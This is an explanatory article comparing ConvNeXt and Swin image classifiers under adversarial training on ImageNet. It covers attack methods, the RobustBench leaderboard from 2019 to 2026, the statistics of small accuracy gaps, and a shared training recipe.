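# ConvNeXt and Swin networks in adversarial training on ImageNet

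## Adversarial training on ImageNet and the two network designs

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually compare classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Modern classifiers label roughly four in five of the validation images correctly. But someone who knows a network's weights can make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on new adversarial examples generated at every step against its current weights.

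ConvNeXt and Swin networks have held the top of the public ranking for this kind of robustness since early 2023. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network descended from the ResNets of 2015. Swin is a transformer, built around attention, an operation that computer vision adopted from language models. The two designs differ in fewer places than one might expect from their names. In the model list of the *RobustBench* software by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the best Swin network is 1.2 percentage points of accuracy above the best plain ConvNeXt. Interpreting a gap of that size requires knowing what the training does, how the test works and, above all, where the designs differ.

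### The attack and its limit

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under the limit that the ImageNet ranking uses, the attacker may change each number by at most 4. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 2, the attacker can set red from 116 to 124, green from 60 to 68, and blue from 0 to 6, because a colour value cannot fall below zero. The attacker can change every pixel at once, so an image at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust independently.

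The technical name for this limit is the L-infinity threat model with radius 4/255. The L-infinity norm measures a change by its largest single entry, and the 255 appears because networks take colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where four steps come to about 0.0157. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general definition. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score that the classifier computes for class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

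$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_\infty \le 4/255, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

An attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. The radius, which limits the size of the change to the image, is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) justify it in *RobustBench* by requiring that the true label stay the same everywhere within the radius. They also call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real-world attacker could rotate an object or put a sticker on it.

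Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Ordinary training gives no robust accuracy. For example, the RobustBench list includes a normally trained ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### One step of adversarial training

The formulation in use today comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average:

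$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training. If the inner loss were small for every image, no permitted attack could succeed, so the objective covers all attacks within the limit rather than one particular method.

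Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Suppose the red value starts at its original 120, the step size is 2, and the gradient is positive for three steps. The value goes to 122, then 124, then 126, and the projection returns it to 124.

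One training step with $k$ attack iterations then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and shift each to a random starting point inside its limit.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss and backward to get its gradient with respect to the pixels, then apply the update. Do this $k$ times with the weights frozen.
3. Run the network forward and backward once more on the attacked images, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

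The last of these steps needs justification because the attacked images themselves depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, shows that for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, since real networks contain kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The evidence for using the gradient anyway is empirical. On small images, PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at very similar loss values, and the adversarial loss fell steadily over training.

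Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ forward-backward passes per image in each epoch (a complete run through the training set), where ordinary training takes one. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, therefore measure training compute as the number of epochs times $k+1$. Fifty epochs with 2 attack steps require 150 passes per image, and 300 epochs with 3 steps require 1,200. Over 1.28 million images, the longer schedule requires about 1.5 billion passes, four times as many as ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

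Mądry and colleagues could use seven attack steps because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixels, so ImageNet studies have mostly used one to three steps. Even so, Singh and colleagues used around 20,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, or about three and a half months on a machine with eight GPUs. They had wanted to include Swin, but their compute budget was too small. Their large study of ConvNeXt against attention-based networks therefore lacks the one that most resembles ConvNeXt.

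Research on adversarial training has considered network architecture from the start. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, although the same networks learned well from clean images. Widening the networks lowered the adversarial loss. They explain that the network has to separate whole boxes around the training images, not just points, which takes a more complicated boundary and hence more capacity. This finding concerns size and leaves open whether two networks of equal size but different construction would perform differently under adversarial training.

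### Measuring robust accuracy

Every published robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (intractable in general), even for networks with a single layer.

Such errors can occur in PGD because the user has to choose its step size. Croce and Hein's APGD replaces the fixed step with an automatic rule. It starts with a step of twice the radius, enough to cross the permitted range in one move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. After each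 halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The user only has to choose the number of iterations. Singh and colleagues also use APGD in training, normally with 2 steps.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is a separate source of trouble. Multiply all of a network's class scores by 1,000 and its decisions stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy can shrink to exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack stops moving. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw class scores). Write $s_c$ for the score of the correct class $c$, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores of all:

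$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\big(\max_{k \neq c} s_k\big) - s_c}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}} .$$

Rescaling the scores changes numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio stays put.

AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
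- FAB, also with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks, because a network can happen to resist one kind. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Their one ImageNet model at radius 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6% on 1,000 images. APGD with cross-entropy alone would have given 31.0%, and Square Attack alone 46.8%. Even the CIFAR-10 model from the careful work of Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points. The choice of attack can therefore change a result by more than the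 gap between the best ConvNeXt and the best Swin, so figures from different attacks should not be used to compare networks that close.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, on 5,000 validation images in the case of ImageNet. A one-point difference there is a difference of 50 images. To save time each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. The benchmark also restricts what may enter:

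- The network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Rounding the pixel values coarsely, for example, flattens the gradient and blinds the attack while adding little real robustness.
- The forward pass must be deterministic. Random components make the gradients noisy, and the same image may get a different answer on each run.
- There must be no optimization loop at inference. Attackers would have to differentiate through the loop, which is very expensive or impossible.

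Croce and colleagues accept that these rules bias the ranking towards defences that a standard test can evaluate, but they prefer this to including defences whose robustness the test would overstate. They also invite attacks tailored to individual models, and when one yields a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, they record the lower figure. Ordinary ConvNeXt and Swin classifiers satisfy all three rules, so the rules favour neither design.

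### Four network designs

A convolution computes each output value as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the input, with the same learned weights at every position. The network represents the image as a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers called channels. In a standard 3x3 convolution, every output channel is computed from all input channels at nine positions. A 1x1 convolution mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions.

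*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the bottleneck block of ResNet-50 to limit training time. In the first stage, a block takes 256 channels, reduces them to 64 with a 1x1 convolution, applies a 3x3 convolution to those 64, and expands them back to 256 with another 1x1 convolution. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output. The convolutions alternate with batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics of the whole batch, and with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) counts 16 such blocks in ResNet-50. They are arranged in four stages, whose grids measure 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on a side. Networks that shrink the grid like this are called hierarchical.

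The plain vision transformer (ViT) does without nearly all of it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the resulting sequence to a transformer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. The network is called "isotropic" because the grid stays the same size from the first block to the last. Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, compares each query with all the keys, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Unlike a convolution's weights, which are fixed after training, attention weights depend on the input image, and in ViT they connect every token with every other.

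That last property gets expensive on fine grids, and it is the problem that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, set out to solve. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, hence a 56 by 56 grid, and computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 tokens. For a grid of $h \times w$ tokens with $C$ channels and windows of side $M$, the costs are

$$\text{global: } 4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C, \qquad \text{windowed: } 4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC .$$

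In the first stage of the smallest model, Swin-T, $C$ is 96. The right-hand term is about 1.9 billion operations for global attention and 0.03 billion for windows, which is 64 times fewer. The whole of Swin-T needs 4.5 billion operations per image. A fixed window grid would divide the image into isolated squares, so every other block shifts the grid by 3 tokens down and across. Tokens on either side of an old border then share a window.

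A Swin block has two halves, each with its own skip connection. The first applies layer normalization, which rescales the channels using only the current image, and then windowed attention with a learned bias for the relative position of each pair of tokens. The second applies layer normalization again, followed by a linear layer that widens the channels fourfold, a GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), and a linear layer that restores the original width. Between stages, the network merges each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one and doubles the channels. The grids have 56, 28, 14 and 7 tokens per side, the same sizes as in a ResNet, and a single window covers the whole image in the last stage.

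ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), keeps this overall design but removes the attention. Its block begins with a 7x7 depthwise convolution, which applies one filter to each channel and so mixes positions but not channels, much as attention averages values over positions. Layer normalization follows, then a 1x1 convolution that widens the channels fourfold, a GELU, and a 1x1 convolution back to the original width. This is called an inverted bottleneck because it is wide in the middle and narrow at the ends, the reverse of ResNet's block. The network's first layer is a patch stem, a 4x4 convolution with stride 4 that divides the image into non-overlapping patches, as in Swin.

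| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7x7 convolution, then max pooling | 4x4 patches | 4x4 patches | 16x16 patches |
| Grid side by stage | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 14 throughout |
| Mixing across positions | 3x3 convolution | 7x7 depthwise convolution | attention in 7x7 windows | attention over all tokens |
| Normalization and activation | batch, ReLU | layer, GELU | layer, GELU | layer, GELU |
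| Parameters (millions) | 25.6 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 22 |
| GFLOPs | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

GFLOPs are billions of multiply-add operations per image, and the suffixes T, S, B and L stand for tiny, small, base and large. The networks in the table's two middle columns are nearly the same, with matching channel widths of 96, 192, 384 and 768. They differ in the mixing step and some consequences of it. A 7x7 depthwise filter on 96 channels has only 4,704 weights, against 36,864 in the linear layers around Swin's attention, which leaves room for more depth, so ConvNeXt-T has 18 blocks where Swin-T has 12. A convolution also centres its 7x7 field on each position, whereas a Swin token near the edge of its window reaches far in one direction and hardly at all in the other until the next block shifts the grid.

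### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt resembles Swin by design. Liu, Mao and colleagues suspected that comparisons of Swin with ResNet mixed the effect of attention with the effects of a dozen other changes, so they added Swin's design choices other than attention to a ResNet-50, one after another. They trained each version on ImageNet with the same settings and three random seeds.

| Change, each added to those above it | Clean accuracy (%) | GFLOPs |
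|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 4.09 |
| Modern training settings | 78.82 | 4.09 |
| Blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 3, 3, 9, 3 | 79.36 | 4.53 |
| 4x4 patch stem | 79.51 | 4.42 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.28 | 2.35 |
| Width from 64 to 96 channels | 80.50 | 5.27 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.64 | 4.64 |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.92 | 4.07 |
| Filter size from 3x3 to 7x7 | 80.57 | 4.15 |
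| GELU in place of ReLU | 80.62 | 4.15 |
| One activation per block | 81.27 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.41 | 4.15 |
| Layer normalization in place of batch normalization | 81.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid (ConvNeXt-T) | 81.97 | 4.49 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.30 | 4.50 |

The largest single gain came from changing the training recipe, before any changes to the network. Training ResNet-50 for 300 epochs instead of 90, with a newer optimizer and much heavier data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. This was about half of Swin-T's original 5.2-point lead over ResNet-50.

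Among the other rows, the patch stem and the GELU added 0.15 and 0.05 points, which is within the variation between seeds, so three runs are too few to establish that either made a difference. For the inverted bottleneck, the gain of 0.14 points is larger than the variation between seeds, but it is still small. The effect of a change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Depthwise convolution appears harmful until the next row widens the network, and layer normalization, which helps slightly here, is known to work poorly in an unmodified ResNet. The table follows only one path from ResNet to ConvNeXt, so the gain at each step does not measure that feature's value in general. In the larger version of the experiment, which went from a ResNet-200 to ConvNeXt-B, the inverted bottleneck added 0.8 points instead of 0.1, and larger filters stopped helping at 5x5.

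By the end of the path, a network without attention had matched Swin. With the full training settings, the final ConvNeXt models lead Swin by 0.8 points at size T (82.1% against 81.3%), 0.1 at S and 0.3 at B. Liu, Mao and colleagues made a similar swap in the isotropic setting, putting ConvNeXt blocks on ViT's fixed 14 by 14 grid. These networks reached 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% at three sizes, compared with 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for ViT. On clean images, then, the choice between convolution and attention for mixing hardly affects accuracy, provided the rest of the network and the training are comparable.

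These design choices were all judged by accuracy on clean images. The ConvNeXt paper tests robustness to natural corruptions, sketches and unusual photographs, but not to adversarial attacks. A feature that makes no difference on clean images could still help or hurt when an attacker shifts all 150,528 colour values in the worst direction. Adversarial training is also a harder optimization problem, which may suit one kind of block better than another. Comparing ConvNeXt with ViT isn't enough to isolate the effect of convolution or attention, because the two networks also differ in patch size and in whether the grid shrinks. Singh and colleagues trained both and declared no clear winner. ConvNeXt and Swin are a closer match, but their results on clean images show that an apparent advantage of architecture can turn out to be an advantage of training. The question is therefore whether convolution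 and attention differ in robust accuracy at all once both kinds of network have been trained well.

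## The leaderboard record from 2019 to 2026

The RobustBench ranking goes back to 2019 and includes both ConvNeXt and Swin networks. The best robust accuracy rose from 29.22% in October 2019 to 59.56% in February 2023, and has risen by 0.12 percentage points since then. The table traces the record using the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. It also includes the two best ConvNeXt classifiers of 2023, which never held the record.

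| Date | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain on previous record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 | |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 | 8.92 |
| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76 | 47.60 | 9.46 |
| February 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | 11.96 |
| February 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 | none |
| March 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 77.00 | 57.70 | none |
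| December 2023 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 | 0.12 |

WideResNet-50-2 is a ResNet-50 whose 3x3 convolutions work on twice as many channels. XCiT-L12 is an unusual transformer that computes attention between channels instead of between positions. The Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L of February 2023 come from ARES-Bench, a study that trained several architectures adversarially and compared them. Singh and colleagues followed in March with a ConvNeXt-L whose convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping convolutions instead of cutting it into patches.

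Clean accuracy rose by 16 points between the ResNet-50 and the ARES-Bench Swin-L, so the later records did not come from giving up clean accuracy for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared every robust model on RobustBench with normally trained ones and found that the ImageNet models were still, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than the same architectures trained normally.

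Models with the same architecture differ widely in robust accuracy. A Swin-B from 2022 has 38.30%, practically the same as the WideResNet from 2020, while the Swin-B from ARES-Bench, only months newer, has 56.16%. That difference of nearly 18 points must come mostly from training. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s also differ, at 26.24%, 29.22% and 34.96%. The table is therefore more than a record of transformers replacing older convolutional networks. Nor does the 12-point jump of February 2023 show how much Swin's design adds, especially as a ConvNeXt made almost the same jump that month.

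### A record that stopped moving

A copy of the list stored in May 2026 still has 59.68% at the top. That entry, a Swin-L trained with a pre-training method called MIMIR, leads the ARES-Bench Swin-L by 6 images out of 5,000, which is too few to show detectable progress. Croce and colleagues warn that even clean accuracy, which involves no attack, can fluctuate slightly with software package versions. One network's clean accuracy is 73.44% on the list and 73.58% in another group's table, a difference of 7 images.

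In July 2026, Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard. The code repository of Croce and colleagues had last changed five months before late August 2025. Researchers probably mostly stopped submitting models, and the leaderboard does not include improvements that nobody submits, so it is not evidence that the field stood still for three years. There was also an earlier gap, with no ImageNet models from 2021 in Bunzel's count. The 59.68% is best taken as the highest score among models submitted up to 2024.

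### Entries built from other networks

Three of the top six entries reuse weights from ARES-Bench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) excludes them from its sample of independent models. The other three are adversarially trained networks, two Swin-L and one ConvNeXt-L.

MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. It blends their outputs with a nonlinear formula and requires no further training. On ImageNet, the robust classifier is the ARES-Bench Swin-L and the non-robust one is a ConvNeXtV2-L. The mixture has a clean accuracy of 81.48%, the highest of any robust entry, and a robust accuracy of 58.50%. Of the 5,000 test images, it classifies 128 more correctly than the Swin-L alone when the images are clean, and 53 fewer when they are attacked.

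The exchange makes sense because the non-robust ConvNeXt can correct some of the Swin-L's mistakes on clean images, but under attack the Swin-L has to outweigh the ConvNeXt's errors. The entry's robust accuracy is therefore not evidence about ConvNeXt's robustness, even though its name includes ConvNeXt. Running it also requires passing each image through two large networks.

MeanSparse changes a single network after training. It inserts an extra operation next to the activation functions, which replaces a feature value $a$ by that feature's mean $\mu$ whenever the two are close:

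$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le t, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $t$ sets how much variation the operation removes. The operation assumes that small variations around the mean matter little for recognizing the image but can be exploited by an attacker. SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse* reports that it raised the robust accuracy of the ARES-Bench Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points. The robust accuracy would have been a clear record, but RobustBench lists the modified Swin-L at 58.92%, below the unmodified network.

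Wherever $a$ is within the threshold, the output of $m$ is constant and its gradient is zero. This hinders gradient-based attacks, as coarse rounding of the pixel values does. An attacker who knows about the operation can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA uses the real operation in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass, which gives the attack a usable gradient. A note on RobustBench attributes the lower score of a CIFAR-10 network to the two versions of APGD combined with BPDA, and the notes give the same reason for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The ImageNet scores fall in the same way, which suggests the same cause.

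| Network | Unmodified (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, lowest known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.48 | 59.64 | 58.22 |

The CIFAR rows use a radius of 8/255. In all four cases, the apparent gain becomes a loss of 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is small enough to be noise.

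The modified Swin-L leads the modified ConvNeXt-L by 2.48 points under AutoAttack alone, but by only 0.70 when the lowest known scores are compared. The AutoAttack lead is more than three times as large because an operation hinders the attack more in Swin-L than in ConvNeXt-L. The website lists both scores in separate columns, and which model ranks first depends on the column used. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack and so names the modified Swin-L, at 62.12%, as the most robust ImageNet model.

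Two further Swin entries, from September 2024, drop the attack from training and penalize the network's input gradients instead. The idea follows from a linear approximation of the inner maximum in adversarial training. If the loss were a straight line within the radius $\epsilon$, the worst change would move every colour value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that

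$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where the last term is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Training the network to keep its gradients small on ordinary images then lowers the approximate worst-case loss, without any search for adversarial examples. The approximation breaks down if the loss curves sharply inside the radius, and a small gradient at the image itself does not rule that out.

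The Swin-L trained this way has a robust accuracy of 53.82%, 5.7 points lower than the ARES-Bench Swin-L, and a slightly higher clean accuracy of 79.36%. The Swin-B has a robust accuracy of 51.56% and a clean accuracy of 77.76%. The difference in robust accuracy between the two Swin-L networks again comes from training, and it is five times the difference between the ARES-Bench Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

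### How small a gap the ranking can resolve

That last difference is 1.08 points, or 54 images. Whether it means anything depends first on the sampling error, which comes from testing on 5,000 images and not on every image the network might meet. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ randomly chosen images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5956 \times 0.4044}{5000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

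which is about 0.7 points for the Swin-L, and the same for the ConvNeXt-L. If the two scores came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{0.69^2 + 0.70^2} \approx 0.98$ points. A gap of 1.08 is then only 1.1 standard errors. Two equally robust networks would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true gap would run from roughly −0.9 to +3.0 points.

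But this calculation is too pessimistic, because both networks were tested on the same 5,000 images. Only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly under attack help show which is more robust. Let $b$ be the number that only the Swin-L gets right and $c$ the number that only the ConvNeXt-L gets right. From the scores, $b-c = 54$. If the networks were equally robust, each of these images would be like a coin toss between them, and the difference would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. The ratio $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ therefore measures how surprising the gap is (this is McNemar's test). The table gives the ratio for several possible values of $b+c$.

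| Images on which one network survives | Swin-L only | ConvNeXt-L only | Gap in standard errors | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,418 | 1,236 | 1,182 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 1.71 | 9% |
| 758 | 406 | 352 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 500 | 277 | 223 | 2.41 | 2% |

The top row shows the case where the two networks fail independently, which is surely wrong because some images are harder than others for any classifier. The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the networks disagree on fewer than about 760 images, or 15% of the test set. The ranking gives only totals, so it does not show which row applies. But both networks are available for download, and anyone with the computing power to run AutoAttack on them could count the disagreements.

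The choice of images affects the scores. Reznik and colleagues used ARES-Bench's figures, measured on a smaller, random sample of 1,000 validation images, and confirmed them on the same sample. On this sample, the Swin-L has a robust accuracy of 62.3% and the ConvNeXt-L 60.1%. Both scores are higher than on RobustBench, and the gap is twice as wide. Clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher for both networks, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points, so neither shift is surprising. The 2.2-point gap is not a second, independent confirmation of Swin's lead, because the networks are the same and some of the images may be too.

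At the next size down the ranking has even less to offer. Four base-size networks are within 17 images of one another:

- Swin-B from ARES-Bench, 56.16%
- ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, 56.14%
- Swin-B with MIMIR, 55.90%
- ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench, 55.82%

The best Swin-B and the best ConvNeXt-B differ by one image. The 17-image gap between the two ARES-Bench networks would pass the 5% significance threshold only if they disagreed on at most 75 of the 5,000 images, which seems unlikely for networks with different mixing operations. The ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem is 0.32 points ahead of the plain version at size B but 0.78 points behind at size L. The two versions come from different studies with different training, so neither difference isolates the effect of the stem.

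Testing on all 50,000 validation images would cut the standard error of an unpaired difference from 0.98 to 0.31 points, but it would require running AutoAttack on ten times as many images. A gap of 1.08 points would then be clear even without pairing, if it persisted. The present test is sufficient for larger gaps. The ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-L leads the XCiT-L12 by 11 points, which is about eleven standard errors, and no reasonable choice of test images would reverse that lead.

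### What the entries leave out

All of this concerns only the choice of test images. An entry is usually one training run, and a second run of the same code from another random starting point would give a somewhat different network. Neither pairing nor a larger test set removes that variation, so a gap could be real for the two networks on the list and still disappear if someone retrained both. Attributing the gap to the architectures would require several runs of each, which few groups can afford at ImageNet scale.

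The leaderboard also records little about how each model was trained. For each submission, Croce and colleagues ask for the paper, the architecture, the use of extra data, the number of forward passes, the attack radius and the scores. Their template has no field for epochs, attack steps, initialization or training compute. Comparing architectures on the leaderboard therefore also means comparing training recipes that it does not show. The ARES-Bench pairs are the leaderboard's best comparison of Swin with ConvNeXt, because one study trained both networks for 300 epochs with three attack steps. But there are only two pairs, at sizes B and L, and the leaderboard has no robust Swin-T or Swin-S to compare with the ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S of Singh and colleagues.

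Submission to RobustBench is voluntary. A team opens a request and supplies its model, and the maintainers then repeat the evaluation independently. This guards against errors in the claimed score but not against selection, since a team that has trained several versions can submit the best one. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, for example, the best of five would on average be about 0.35 points above the mean, which is as large as the gap between the ARES-Bench Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

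Some strong models are missing from RobustBench's downloadable list. Teams may keep their weights private, in which case the model appears only on the website, and other teams never submit. ARES-Bench also trained a ViT-B that is not on RobustBench, so Reznik and colleagues had to fetch it from the study's own collection. Its robust accuracy on the 1,000-image sample is 49.7%, about as good as that of the ConvNeXt-T on the list. Robust classifiers trained on web-scale image collections are also missing. An architecture's absence from the top of the list is therefore weak evidence against it, and the many Swin and ConvNeXt entries there partly reflect what a few groups chose to train and submit.

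## One training recipe applied to several architectures

ARES-Bench is closer to a controlled comparison of architectures than the leaderboard is. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained twelve networks on ImageNet: three Swins, three ConvNeXts, two plain ViTs and four ResNets. They used the same training recipe for all the Swins, ConvNeXts and ViTs. The full benchmark has 55 models, including seven robust ones from other groups and 36 without adversarial training.

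### The recipe

The recipe adapts Swin's settings for ordinary training. The attack is three-step PGD, and each step moves a colour value by two thirds of the radius, or about 2.67 on the 0 to 255 scale. Three steps total 8, which is just enough to move a value from one end of the permitted range to the other. Training lasts 300 epochs in batches of 512 images, or about 750,000 weight updates.

The optimizer is AdamW, which scales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The learning rate rises to 0.0005 over 5 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve. The recipe omits weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, whereas Singh and colleagues set it to 0.05.

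Several other settings make the training images or their labels harder to memorize. RandAugment applies random distortions such as shears and contrast changes, and further steps jitter the colours and erase random rectangles. Mixup blends two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

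Combining a dog image and a car image with $\lambda = 0.7$ gives an image that is 70% dog and 30% car, with a label split in the same proportions. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it over all classes.

The network that Liu and colleagues test at the end is a running average of the weights during training,

$$\tilde{w}_t = \beta\,\tilde{w}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t ,$$

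with $\beta = 0.9998$. The average reaches back over roughly the last 5,000 updates, or two epochs.

The ResNets had different training, because Liu and colleagues considered some of these strategies unsuitable for them.

| Setting | Swin, ConvNeXt, ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | SGD with momentum |
| Epochs | 300 | 95 |
| Forward-backward passes per image | 1,200 | 380 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
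| Decay of the learning rate | cosine curve | tenfold cut every 30 epochs |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the older optimizer and uses one learning rate for all weights. Liu and colleagues list the remaining settings as identical, but Reznik and colleagues say the ResNet-101 was trained with weaker augmentation than the other networks.

### Robust accuracy by family and size

Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random validation images, while Croce and colleagues list scores on 5,000 images for four of the twelve networks.

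| Network | Clean accuracy, 1,000 images (%) | Robust accuracy, 1,000 images (%) | Robust accuracy, 5,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 59.56 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 58.48 |
| Swin-B | 76.6 | 57.3 | 56.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2 | 56.8 | 55.82 |
| Swin-S | 76.6 | 55.6 | |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3 | 54.3 | |
| ViT-B | 74.7 | 49.7 | |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4 | 46.7 | |
| ViT-S | 70.7 | 43.7 | |
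| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 70.5 | 39.3 | |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 34.1 | |

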